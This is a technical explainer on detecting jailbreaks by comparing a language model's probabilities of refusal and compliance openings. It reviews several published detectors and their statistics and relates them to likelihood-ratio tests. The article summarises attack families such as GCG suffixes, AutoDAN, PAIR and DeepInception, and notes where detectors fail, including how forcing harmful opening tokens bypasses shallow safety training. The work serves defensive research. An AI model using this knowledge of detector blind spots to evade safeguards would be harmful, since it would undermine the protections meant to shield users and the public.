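# Jailbreak detection as a hypothesis test on compliance and refusal likelihoods

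## Background on refusals, jailbreaks and statistical tests

Jailbreak detection means deciding whether someone wrote a prompt to get around a language model's safety training. One family of detectors measures the probability that the model assigns to a refusal, with an opening like "I'm sorry, but", and to a compliant reply, with an opening like "Sure, here is". These detectors flag the prompt when refusal is likely enough relative to compliance. This procedure resembles a likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test under certain conditions, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

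### How a model assigns probability to a reply

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is", where the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. To write a reply, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result.

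The probability of a whole phrase follows by multiplication. For tokens a, b and c after a prompt x, the chain rule of probability gives

P(a, b, c | x) = P(a | x) × P(b | x, a) × P(c | x, a, b)

where the bar means "given". The model need not actually write the phrase. Software can append it to the prompt and read off the probability at each position, so a detector can score an opening prefix (a short fixed start of a reply) that the model would almost never produce.

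In a hypothetical example that counts each word as one token and ignores commas, a model responding to a harmful request gives "I'm" a probability of 0.9, then "sorry" 0.8, then "but" 0.95. The refusal opening "I'm sorry, but" therefore has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. For the compliant opening "Sure, here is", the three probabilities are 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.009, so the refusal is 76 times as probable. The model spreads the remaining 0.307 over all other openings, such as "I cannot".

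In practice, engineers work with logarithms because the product of many probabilities quickly becomes very small. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) gives the example of 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each, so the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.000014. Logarithms turn the product into a sum with one term per token. In the invented example, the natural log-probabilities are −0.38 for the refusal and −4.71 for the compliant opening. Subtracting the second from the first gives 4.33. This difference is the simplest form of the compliance–refusal score, s(x), and a high value means that the model is more likely to refuse than to comply.

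### Why harmful requests make refusals probable

A language model trained only on general text has no strong tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it to imitate example replies that decline harmful requests. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and a reward signal makes the better ones more likely. Both steps make refusal tokens more likely when a request looks harmful.

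Much of that shift is in the first few words of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They then took the Llama model as it was before safety training and forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, which is most of the reduction that safety training achieves. When they forced the safety-trained models to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

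This concentration makes a short prefix informative, but it depends on how the model was trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method aimed at more than the first few tokens. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, it suppresses unsafe replies about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.

Refusals are also more uniform than compliant replies. In *SDialog*, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) averaged the first-token probabilities of Llama-3 8B Instruct over sets of harmful and harmless requests. After harmless requests, the most likely token, "Here", averaged only 0.26, so no single phrase captures most compliant replies. After harmful requests, the token "I" averaged 0.95, as in "I cannot assist with that request". A handful of phrases can therefore capture most of a model's refusals.

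Newer training blurs the line between compliance and refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI moved away from all-or-nothing refusals with GPT-5. Their reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an unsafe reply gets no reward and a flat refusal gets less than a refusal with useful alternatives. When a user asked for technical details about igniting fireworks at a distance, GPT-5 opened with "Sorry", withheld the figures and offered general safety advice. The older model o3's refusals tracked how malicious the prompt looked. It had answered the same question in full, yet it refused a blunter request for the same information.

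A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks exploit the model's dependence on how a request looks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks, including odd-looking strings added to the end of a request, translation into Zulu, persuasive rewording, and splitting one request into innocent-looking parts.

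### Alarms, misses and thresholds

A statistical test chooses between two hypotheses about where an observation came from. In jailbreak detection, the null hypothesis is that a prompt comes from benign traffic, and the alternative is that it comes from jailbreak traffic. The detector computes a single numerical score for the prompt. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the prompt, which means rejecting the null hypothesis.

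A detector makes a false positive, or Type I error, when it flags a benign prompt, and a false negative, or Type II error, when it lets a jailbreak through. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of level and power for a different detection problem: a test has level α if its probability of a Type I error is at most α, and its power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true.

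Suppose that 1,000 benign prompts and 10 jailbreaks reach a detector, and that its operator tries three thresholds. The counts are invented.

| Threshold | Benign prompts flagged (of 1,000) | Jailbreaks flagged (of 10) | FPR | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 6 | 0.5% | 60% | 55% |
| Middle | 20 | 8 | 2% | 80% | 29% |
| Low | 50 | 9 | 5% | 90% | 15% |

At the middle threshold, the detector makes 20 Type I errors and 2 Type II errors. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags, 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The true-positive rate (TPR), which is the power of the test, is the share of jailbreaks that it flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Together the two rates make up the operating point. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks, 8 out of 28, or 29%.

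The base rate, π, is the share of jailbreaks in the stream, here 10 out of 1,010, or just under 1%. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide at this rate, since a detector that never raised an alarm would still classify about 99% of the prompts correctly. Researchers can choose the base rate of a test set. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) matched 417 harmful prompts with 417 benign ones on the same topics, so half of its test set was harmful.

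Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also flags more benign prompts. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots this tradeoff, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. It starts at the corner where the detector flags nothing and ends at the corner where it flags everything. The area under the curve, or AUC (some papers write AUROC), summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Connecting the three operating points in the table and the two corners with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.94, so the jailbreak has the higher score in about 9,400 of the example's 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 pairs of one jailbreak and one benign prompt. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, whereas precision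 does, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out for detectors of deceptive audio and video.

A model's ordinary refusals already act as a detector with a single operating point. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) count refusals of harmful prompts as hits and refusals of benign ones as false alarms. On reworded requests across fifteen open models, refusals caught 32% of the harmful prompts. A monitor that read the models' internal activations just before the reply caught 44% at the same false-positive rate. A graded score can do better than a yes-or-no refusal because it also registers cases where the model nearly refused.

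### What counts as a positive

All of these rates depend on the positive class, the prompts that the detector should flag. Papers on jailbreak detection define this class in at least three ways: as harmful requests, as jailbreak attempts or as successful jailbreaks.

Three users each ask a model for instructions on breaking into a neighbour's house. The first asks in plain words, and the model refuses. This prompt is a harmful request but not a jailbreak attempt. The second puts the request in a story meant to get past the model's training, and the model refuses again. This prompt is both a harmful request and a failed jailbreak attempt. The third disguises the request in a way that works, and the model supplies usable instructions. Only the third prompt is positive under all three definitions.

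*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares refusal and agreement openings to detect harmful prompts, so all three users are positives under its definition. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency (2025), defines a jailbreak by its intent to circumvent restrictions on a model's output, which includes the second and third users whatever the model replied. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) also targets intent. Its experiment gave GPT-5 the user's side of a conversation and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. The detection rate was 65.9%, rising to 78.0% when the instructions included a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques.

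A jailbreak's success is harder to define, because it depends on more than the prompt. Mishra and colleagues compared fifteen models and found that each pair disagreed on whether to refuse for 115 to 317 of the test prompts, so a wrapping that works on one model can fail on another. Success also depends on the surrounding system. Xin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the reply passes the output filter and a judge finds the result harmful. The absence of a refusal is not enough either. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also requires a relevant answer with detailed and accurate guidance, which excludes a reply that agrees to help and then rambles. For the same reason, *WildGuard* (2024), a moderation tool, separately labels the harmfulness of the request, the harmfulness of the reply and the presence of a refusal.

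*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used automated evaluators and notes that one can label an attack a success while another labels it a failure, even when both judge the same reply. One evaluator looks for a specified harmful behaviour in the reply, while another breaks the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. Tehabsim and colleagues checked two sets of such labels by hand and found that they did not reliably track actionable harm. They interpret their own true positive rates (TPRs) as the share of attack prompts detected and make no claim about harmful outputs prevented.

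The choice can change a detector's apparent quality even when its alarms stay the same. At the middle threshold in the table, the detector flagged 8 of 10 jailbreaks. If 3 of the 10 would have drawn harmful help from the model, and the 2 missed prompts are among those 3, the TPR is 80% for jailbreak attempts and 33% for successful jailbreaks. Plain harmful requests raise a separate problem because they are neither benign traffic nor jailbreaks. A detector that measures how strongly the model leans toward refusal will very probably flag them. Some researchers will count those flags as hits, some will count them as false alarms, and others will leave such prompts out of the test set.

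Here, "jailbreak" means an attempt unless success is specified. Three questions remain about a detector that thresholds the compliance–refusal score. The first is whether the test is optimal, meaning that no other test with the same FPR would catch more jailbreaks. The second is whether a threshold that gives a 1% FPR on one set of prompts still gives 1% on the next. The third is whether reported AUCs and TPRs describe what an operator would see in deployment, where jailbreaks may be a tiny share of the traffic.

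## How detectors measure a lean toward compliance or refusal

A score that compares one refusal opening with one compliant opening depends on the choice of phrases, since a model may refuse in words that the detector doesn't check. Prefix Probing, which Yang and colleagues built to detect harmful prompts, uses five refusal openings and five compliant ones, found by an automatic search on the model itself. Other detectors use no fixed phrases and instead measure the model's confidence in its first token, the shape of the probability distribution, or changes in that distribution during the reply.

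### Searching for the openings

The search needs a small set of labelled instructions. Yang and colleagues took 30 harmful and 30 harmless ones from Aegis 1.0, a content-safety dataset from the chip maker Nvidia. For each candidate opening, the search computes the average log-probability per token, separately over the harmless and the harmful instructions. The separation of the opening is the gap between these two averages:

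Δ = μ(harmless) − μ(harmful)

A large positive Δ means that the model is more likely to produce the opening after harmless instructions, so the opening is a candidate for the agreement set. A large negative Δ makes it a candidate for the refusal set.

Nobody can test every possible opening, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of just three tokens. The search therefore builds openings one token at a time. At each step, it tries the model's most probable next tokens and keeps the few extensions with the largest Δ in either direction, including some of each sign so that neither set ends up empty. It then extends those, up to a maximum length. Yang and colleagues then removed redundant and weak candidates by hand.

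### From token probabilities to a score

For a new prompt x, the detector computes the average log-probability per token of each opening. It averages these values over the refusal set and over the agreement set, and subtracts:

s(x) = mean over refusal openings − mean over agreement openings

Each additional token lowers an opening's likelihood, so dividing by the number of tokens keeps long openings comparable with short ones.

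Suppose a user asks, inside a short story, how to pick a neighbour's lock. A hypothetical detector has only two openings for compliance and two for refusal, and each word counts as one token. The probabilities are invented.

| Opening | Set | Token probabilities | Log-probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help" | Refusal | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | −0.51, −0.69, −0.92 | −0.71 |
| "Sorry" | Refusal | 0.05 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
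| "Sure" | Agreement | 0.04 | −3.22 | −3.22 |
| "Here is how" | Agreement | 0.08, 0.50, 0.20 | −2.53, −0.69, −1.61 | −1.61 |

The refusal openings average −1.85 and the agreement openings −2.41, so s(x) is 0.56. With a threshold of 0, the detector flags the prompt. Yang and colleagues say only that their own threshold is fixed, not how they chose it.

The formula gives every opening in a set the same weight, even if the model never uses it. Suppose the model in the example is just as likely to refuse, but starts with "Unfortunately" more often than "Sorry", and the probability of "Sorry" is 0.0005 instead of 0.05. The score then falls by 2.30 to −1.74, and the prompt passes. For this reason alone, a list of phrases that suits one model can fail on another, which is a reason to search for phrases on each model separately.

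The extra computation is small because the detector can reuse work the model has already done. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, that it uses to process later tokens. Serving software keeps these numbers in a cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each word of the reply. Prefix Probing attaches its openings to the same cache, so the model only has to process the tokens of the openings, however long the prompt is. On Llama 3.1 70B, the cache cut the additional time per prompt from 246 to 15 milliseconds. Across the eight models Yang and colleagues tested, the additional time was between 3 and 15 milliseconds.

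Yang and colleagues call the method black-box because it does not use the model's internal activations. But it needs the probability of text that the model did not write, which a service may not supply if it returns only the few most likely tokens at each position.

### How well the score finds harmful prompts

The eight open models came from the Llama 3.1, Phi-4, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues ran them on 7,336 prompts from five datasets and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR at a single threshold. F1 is high only if both are high. Mean F1 over the five datasets, on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from 78.6 for Qwen3-32B to 86.1 for Qwen2.5-72B.

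Guard models, which developers train to classify prompts, reached similar figures. The best two, WildGuard and the largest version of Qwen3Guard, averaged 85.6. Asking each of the eight models directly whether a prompt was safe gave 82.9 to 86.7, so the openings provided nearly as much information about a prompt's safety as asking directly. For about 5% of the harmful prompts in one dataset, a model classified the prompt as unsafe when asked but still gave a harmful answer when it received the prompt normally, a failure that a separate check can catch.

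Prefix Probing is weaker on jailbreaks than its average scores suggest. Four of the datasets cover general content safety, and the fifth, WildGuardTest, covers a wide range of jailbreak strategies. On WildGuardTest, Prefix Probing scored 80.8 to 82.1 with the three models that Yang and colleagues compared with guards, while WildGuard scored 88.9 and Qwen3Guard scored 89.7. One likely reason is that the search used instructions from a general content-safety dataset, so it didn't favour openings that still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones after an attacker disguises the request.

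The benefit of searching for openings varied greatly between models. Yang and colleagues compared the searched openings with five hand-written pairs, such as "Sure, I'll explain in detail" and "Sorry, I can't assist with this request". The searched openings raised the AUC from 0.299 to 0.840 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.685 to 0.871 on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.873 to 0.874 on Qwen2.5-32B.

The hand-written openings did worse than guessing on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that can write a chain of thought before its answer. "Sure" and "Sorry" are not natural ways to begin a chain of thought, so their probabilities may reflect something other than whether the model will refuse. The transfer results fit this explanation. Openings from a small model worked well on larger models of the same family, but openings from reasoning models worked poorly on conversational models, and vice versa.

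The search can do slightly worse than hand-written openings where those already work. Yang and colleagues repeated it on Qwen2.5-72B with starting instructions from three different datasets and got AUCs of 0.903, 0.906 and 0.915, compared with 0.912 for the hand-written openings. The number of openings mattered more. On this model, a single searched pair scored 0.877 and took 5 milliseconds, while five pairs scored 0.915 and took 14.

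### The odd openings that the search found

Some of the openings found by the search are ones a person might have written. For Llama 3.1 70B, the agreement set includes "Yes, I can" and "I'd be happy to", and the refusal set includes "I can't assist" and "This is extremely dangerous". For Qwen2.5-72B, all five refusal openings begin with "I", and four continue with "strongly", as in "I strongly discourage".

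Other openings mix languages or break off mid-word. The refusal set for Qwen2.5-32B includes "我坚决" (Chinese for "I firmly") and "I strongly 反对" ("I strongly oppose"). One refusal opening for Phi-4 is the fragment "disc". Every agreement opening for Qwen3-8B starts with the Vietnamese word "Câm", sometimes followed by "Okay, great" on a new line.

Qwen3-32B has the strangest set. Its agreement openings are "den's", "denison", "denotes", "denisa" and "den is". Its refusal openings start with "orry," (apparently "Sorry" without its first letter) and continue after blank lines with phrases such as "creating harmful" or "creating dangerous".

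These results arise because the search selects openings by the gap in their log-probability between two groups of instructions, and an opening doesn't have to mean yes or no to be selected. A model that would almost never begin a reply with "denotes" still assigns the word a tiny probability, and that probability can be consistently higher after harmless instructions. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred million is as large as the difference between 100% and 1%.

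On some models, the score may therefore measure something other than a lean toward refusal. Two of the refusal openings for Qwen3-8B are "Harming" and "Hateful", which name a subject rather than decline anything. Their probability could rise because the prompt is about harm, whether or not the model is going to refuse. The score would then partly detect the prompt's topic. It still works to a degree, since the "den" openings gave Qwen3-32B an AUC of 0.827 on thousands of prompts not used in the search. But that result alone gives an operator less reason to expect the score to work on a new kind of prompt than evidence that it tracks refusals would.

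### Scores that ignore which words are likely

A detector can also measure how certain the model is about its first token. A jailbreak puts the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse, which might spread the probability over several first tokens. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) flags a prompt when the probability of the most likely first token is too low. A prompt gets the same score whether the model is 95% certain to begin with "I", on the way to a refusal, or with "Sure".

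First-token confidence alone proved unreliable. Chen and colleagues tested it against AutoDAN, an attack that generates readable jailbreaks by mutating and recombining earlier ones. The AUC was 0.887 on Llama-2-7B but 0.047 on Vicuna-13B, which means Vicuna-13B was more confident after the jailbreak than after the benign prompt in about 95% of pairs. Reversing the score would turn 0.047 into 0.953, but an operator would have to know in advance which models and attacks require this.

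Chen and colleagues' method, Free Jailbreak Detection, puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the user's prompt. They found that this raises the model's confidence on benign prompts more than on jailbreaks. They suggest that a jailbreak's text takes up so much of the model's attention that the instruction has little effect. Adding the instruction raised the AUC on Vicuna-13B from 0.047 to 0.937.

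The method also rescales the model's logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Dividing all logits by a temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities and can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. Chen and colleagues give an example with a three-token vocabulary. The top token has a probability of 0.73 with logits of 10, 9 and 1, and 0.79 with logits of 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities fall to 0.62 and 0.58, which reverses their order. The top token loses more probability when the remainder is spread over several tokens.

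Most of the improvement came from the instruction. For AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B, the AUC was 0.162 with neither change, 0.171 with temperature alone, 0.786 with the instruction alone and 0.796 with both. On Guanaco-13B, however, the instruction lowered the AUC against AutoDAN from 0.771 to 0.747. Against AdvPrompter, an attack in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, it lowered the AUC on Vicuna-13B from 0.902 to 0.722.

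The method requires no extra run of the model, because the detector takes its measurement from the reply that the user will receive. On Llama 2, a batch of prompts that normally took 394 seconds took 396. However, the user gets an answer to a slightly different prompt from the one they wrote, and choosing the temperature requires some labelled jailbreaks. A variant learns the best instruction from jailbreak examples, which raised the AUC against AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B from 0.796 to 0.997.

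Yang and colleagues included Free Jailbreak Detection in their comparison. Its mean F1 was between 65.7 and 77.1, below that of Prefix Probing on all eight models. This test put the method at a disadvantage because it detects hesitation, and a model can refuse a plainly harmful request without hesitating.

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses more of the distribution. Its detector takes the negative logarithms of the 50 largest probabilities at each of the first five positions of the reply, which gives 250 numbers per prompt. These numbers show how the probability is spread but not which tokens it belongs to. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two labelled groups, then sorts prompts into attacked and benign.

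Candogan and colleagues trained and tested the classifier only on jailbreaks that had succeeded. On Llama 2, it caught 99.75% of attacks by GCG, which adds an optimized string of odd characters to a request, and 100% of AutoDAN attacks. It flagged at most 0.25% of prompts in each of two benign datasets. On Vicuna, it caught 99% of GCG attacks but only 79% of PAIR attacks, in which one language model rewrites a prompt until it works, and it flagged about 12% of benign prompts. For GPT-4, whose interface revealed only the five most likely tokens, the classifier used those five at 25 positions. It caught 85% of 40 attacks, with a false positive rate of 9.5%.

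The classifier needs few training examples, but its performance depends on which attacks they come from. One successful jailbreak per attack type was enough to catch 96.6% of attacks on Llama 2. On Vicuna, however, a classifier trained on GCG attacks caught no AutoDAN attacks, and vice versa. A classifier trained on PAIR caught 84% of persuasive rewording attacks, which, like PAIR, use a language model to write prompts.

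The Vicuna classifier also mistook unfamiliar benign prompts for jailbreaks. It flagged 67.6% of prompts from a programming dataset absent from its training data. After Candogan and colleagues added 200 examples from that dataset to the training data, it flagged 8.6%. The Llama 2 classifier flagged 0.2% even without those examples. Such a classifier learns how particular attacks and benign prompts affect one model's probabilities, and on Vicuna the patterns it learned did not distinguish jailbreaks in general.

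### Scores taken while the model replies

Prefix Probing scores a prompt before the reply begins. A model may switch between complying and refusing after its first few words, so a detector that keeps measuring has more evidence. Temporal Logit Observability, the method in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), computes a margin between compliance and refusal at every token of the reply. It uses 21 compliance terms, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and 26 refusal terms, such as "I can't", "policy" and "illegal". At each step, it averages the ten highest logits among the tokens in each list and subtracts the refusal average from the compliance average. A positive margin indicates a lean toward compliance, which is the opposite of the sign convention for s(x).

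The subtraction matters because the two averages are highly correlated (0.979), and their shared variation mostly reflects the overall scale of the logits at that moment. In one comparison, the mean margin over the reply separated successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal average alone.

Park and colleagues' main experiment used 60 harmful requests, three attacks and four open models, for a total of 720 attempts. A judge model rated 285 as successful. They then tested how well the margin separated successes from failures, without any benign prompts. The margin just before the first token of the reply had an AUC of 0.680. Its average over the first five tokens had an AUC of 0.771, and the step at which refusal first overtook compliance had an AUC of 0.784. A simple keyword check for refusals scored 0.748, so the logits added only a little.

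The pooled figures also hide large differences. For GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the crossing step had an AUC of 0.987, though only 5 of the 60 attacks had succeeded. For GCG on Qwen2.5 7B, where 46 had succeeded, the AUC was 0.519, barely better than guessing. The word lists are fixed and in English. Park and colleagues found that on Qwen the margin often did not track the refusal signal in the model's internal activations.

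Park and colleagues also turned the crossing step into a rule for stopping replies. If refusal has not overtaken compliance within five tokens, the system replaces the reply with a standard refusal. The rule cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.6% to 13.1%, but it prevented no successes for one of the three attacks, which spreads its pressure over four turns of conversation.

The rule produced no false alarms on plain benign questions but halted 46.0% of benign requests formatted like attacks. The absence of false alarms is surprising because the rule, as Park and colleagues state it, halts any reply in which compliance stays ahead for five tokens, and helpful answers might be expected to do that. The result would mean that refusal terms overtook compliance terms early in every one of those answers. A margin of zero would then be a poor dividing line between helping and refusing,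 even if the margin is useful for comparing harmful replies with each other.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the word lists with a separate trained language model of 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. (It is unrelated to the monitor for AI agents of the same name that *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) evaluates.) The model takes as input the prompt and, for each of roughly the first ten steps of the reply, the 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities. It converts each step's tokens into vectors and averages them, weighted by probability. The average therefore differs between a step at which "Sure" and "Sorry" were about equally likely and one at which "Sure" was certain, even if the reply continued with "Sure" both times.

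The detector estimates the probability that the finished reply will be unsafe. To create the training targets, Huang and colleagues paused replies to 3,000 harmful prompts after a few tokens, sampled 16 continuations from each point and had a classifier judge them. If 4 of the 16 were unsafe, the target was 0.25. The other detectors instead use signs that may accompany harmful output.

The Brier score measures the error of these forecasts, here as the average squared difference between the prediction and the target. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, ProbGuard scored 0.014 and the best of 13 other guards scored 0.115. A version of ProbGuard that received only the words already written, without the probabilities of alternative words, scored 0.016. On Llama 3 8B, the gap between the two versions was somewhat wider, at 0.023 with the probabilities and 0.029 without them. Most of ProbGuard's advantage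 over other guards therefore seems to come from training on sampled outcomes, and a smaller part from the probabilities.

Huang and colleagues also tested the guard against six attacks on Qwen3-8B. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time on requests from one benchmark and 37.8% on another. With the largest guard, the rates fell to 0.8% and 0.7%. The guard rarely let these attacks through at the chosen threshold, but a guard that stopped every reply would have brought both rates to zero. Huang and colleagues give no false-positive rate for ProbGuard on benign prompts, so the results do not give an operating point.

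### Opposite alarms from the same margin

The five methods measure different things and count different outcomes as hits, so their published figures cannot be ranked against one another.

| Detector | What the score uses | Jailbreak examples needed | Positive class in the tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix Probing | Probabilities of ten fixed openings, before the reply | None; 30 harmful and 30 harmless instructions for the search | Harmful prompts | 3–15 milliseconds more per prompt |
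| Free Jailbreak Detection | Probability of the likeliest first token, after an added instruction | Some, to choose the temperature | Jailbreaks | About 0.5% more running time; changes the prompt |
| Single Pass Detection | 50 largest probabilities at each of five positions | Successful ones, from each family of attacks | Successful jailbreaks | 0.2–0.4 seconds per prompt in total |
| Temporal Logit Observability | Logits of compliance and refusal terms at every token | None for the margin itself | Successful jailbreaks, compared with failed ones | No additional model run, but access to full logits |
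| ProbGuard | The prompt and 50 likeliest tokens at about ten steps | None specifically; 3,000 harmful prompts with sampled replies | Unsafe replies | A second model; 13–36 seconds per 1,000 prompts |

Prefix Probing flags a prompt when the model leans toward refusal, whereas the stopping rule of Park and colleagues halts a reply when the model does not lean toward refusal soon enough. These opposite criteria can both work because Prefix Probing separates harmful prompts from benign ones, while the stopping rule separates attacks that succeed from attacks that the model is already refusing.

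Park and colleagues found that, just before the reply began, the margin was on average closer to refusal for harmful prompts than for benign prompts in the same attack format. This held for all twelve combinations of model and attack, though the gap was negligible in one. Detectors like Prefix Probing depend on this difference.

The margins of successful jailbreaks were often closer to the benign average than those of harmful prompts overall. DeepInception, an attack that places the request in a ready-made template, succeeded 23 times out of 60 on Gemma 2 9B. The average margin of those successes lay 72% of the way from the average for all harmful prompts to the average for benign ones. For GCG's five successes on Llama, the margin was level with the benign average. GCG's successes on Qwen lay only 1% of the way, but they made up 46 of the 60 harmful prompts and so largely determined the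 harmful average.

The difference continued during the reply, when the average margin favoured compliance in 92.3% of successful jailbreaks and 49.7% of failed ones. A detector that flags a lean toward refusal will therefore tend to catch a higher share of the attempts the model would have refused anyway than of those that succeed.

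## When a compliance–refusal score is a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio Λ(x) gives the most powerful test, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Λ(x) compares how probable a prompt is in two streams of traffic, whereas the compliance–refusal score s(x) compares how probable two replies are after a single prompt. Under certain assumptions about how the model refuses, Λ(x) and s(x) rank prompts in the same order, so a test on s(x) is also most powerful. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real models.

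### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Let f₁(x) be the probability of prompt x among jailbreaks and f₀(x) its probability among benign prompts. A likelihood-ratio test flags x when Λ(x) = f₁(x)/f₀(x) is greater than a constant k. *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) showed that no other test with the same or a lower false positive rate has a higher true positive rate.

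The proof is short. This version follows a set of lecture notes, *M4056 Hypothesis Testing IV* (2010). Let R be the set of prompts that the likelihood-ratio test flags, and R′ the set that some rival test flags, where the rival's FPR is no higher. Write 1_R(x) for a function that is 1 if x is in R and 0 otherwise. Then for every prompt,

[1_R(x) − 1_R′(x)] × [f₁(x) − k f₀(x)] ≥ 0

If x is in R, the second bracket is positive and the first is 0 or 1. If x is not in R, the second bracket is zero or negative and the first is 0 or −1. The product is never negative in either case. Summing over all prompts turns the terms with f₁ into TPRs and the terms with f₀ into FPRs:

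(TPR − TPR′) − k (FPR − FPR′) ≥ 0

Since the rival's FPR is no higher, FPR − FPR′ ≥ 0, and therefore TPR ≥ TPR′.

The same inequality shows that a detector using another score can match the likelihood-ratio test only if it flags the same prompts, except for prompts whose ratio is exactly k and prompts that never occur. So, for at least some thresholds, a detector that ranks prompts in a different order from Λ misses jailbreaks that it could have caught at the same FPR.

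Another set of notes, *Hypothesis Testing*, gives a numerical example in which an observation takes one of twelve values. Value 4 has a probability of 0.006 under the null hypothesis and 0.120 under the alternative, so its ratio is 20, the highest of the twelve. Values 7, 10, 9, 2 and 3 have the next highest ratios. A test that flags these six values has an FPR of 22.0% and a TPR of 59.6%. Value 12 is the most probable value under the alternative, but it is even more probable under the null, so flagging it alone gives an FPR of 21.4% and a TPR of only 16.9%. Similarly, a prompt typical of jailbreaks can be poor evidence of one if it is also common in benign traffic.

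With only twelve values, the FPR changes in jumps. Flagging values 4 and 7 gives 1.7%, and adding value 10 gives 5.1%. A test can reach a rate in between by flagging value 10 at random. Flagging it half the time gives an FPR of 3.4% and a TPR of 30.4%. Rose and colleagues include this random step in their definition of the likelihood-ratio test, but detectors seldom need it because two prompts rarely have exactly the same score.

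A detector can replace Λ with any score that strictly increases with it, such as log Λ, because the score puts prompts in the same order and so flags the same sets. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) uses this fact to study classifiers that may decline to answer. However, the lemma requires the distributions f₀ and f₁ to be fixed, which is a problem when an attacker can choose f₁.

### Two ratios with different ingredients

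Written out in full, the two quantities are

Λ(x) = P(x | jailbreak traffic) / P(x | benign traffic)

s(x) = log [P(refusal | x) / P(compliance | x)]

Λ(x) compares the probability of the prompt x under two populations of prompts, while s(x) takes the prompt as fixed and compares the model's probabilities of complying and refusing. Because Λ(x) depends only on the traffic and s(x) only on the model, retraining the model can change s(x) but not Λ(x), and a new wave of attacks can change Λ(x) but not s(x).

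Suppose that 1% of jailbreaks and 0.01% of benign prompts use a particular story template. If we treat all prompts that use the template as one prompt, Λ is 100 and log Λ is 4.61. Suppose also that the model refuses these prompts with probability 0.2 and complies with probability 0.8, so s is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. At these frequencies, the template is strong evidence of a jailbreak, but s is negative because the model usually complies. If attackers use the template less often, so that it appears in only 0.01% of jailbreaks, Λ falls to 1 and s is still −1.39.

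### How Bayes' rule connects them

Bayes' rule converts Λ(x) into the odds that a prompt is a jailbreak:

P(jailbreak | x) / P(benign | x) = Λ(x) × π/(1 − π)

Here π is the base rate. Now suppose that the model's odds of refusing each prompt are equal to these odds. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

s(x) = log Λ(x) + log(π/(1 − π))

The last term is the same for every prompt, so s(x) and Λ(x) rank prompts identically. Flagging prompts with s(x) above t is the same as flagging those with Λ(x) above k = eᵗ(1 − π)/π, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same FPR detects more jailbreaks. With a base rate of 1%, the last term is −4.60, so a score of 0 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. This means the model is equally likely to refuse or comply when a prompt is 99 times as probable among jailbreaks as among benign prompts.

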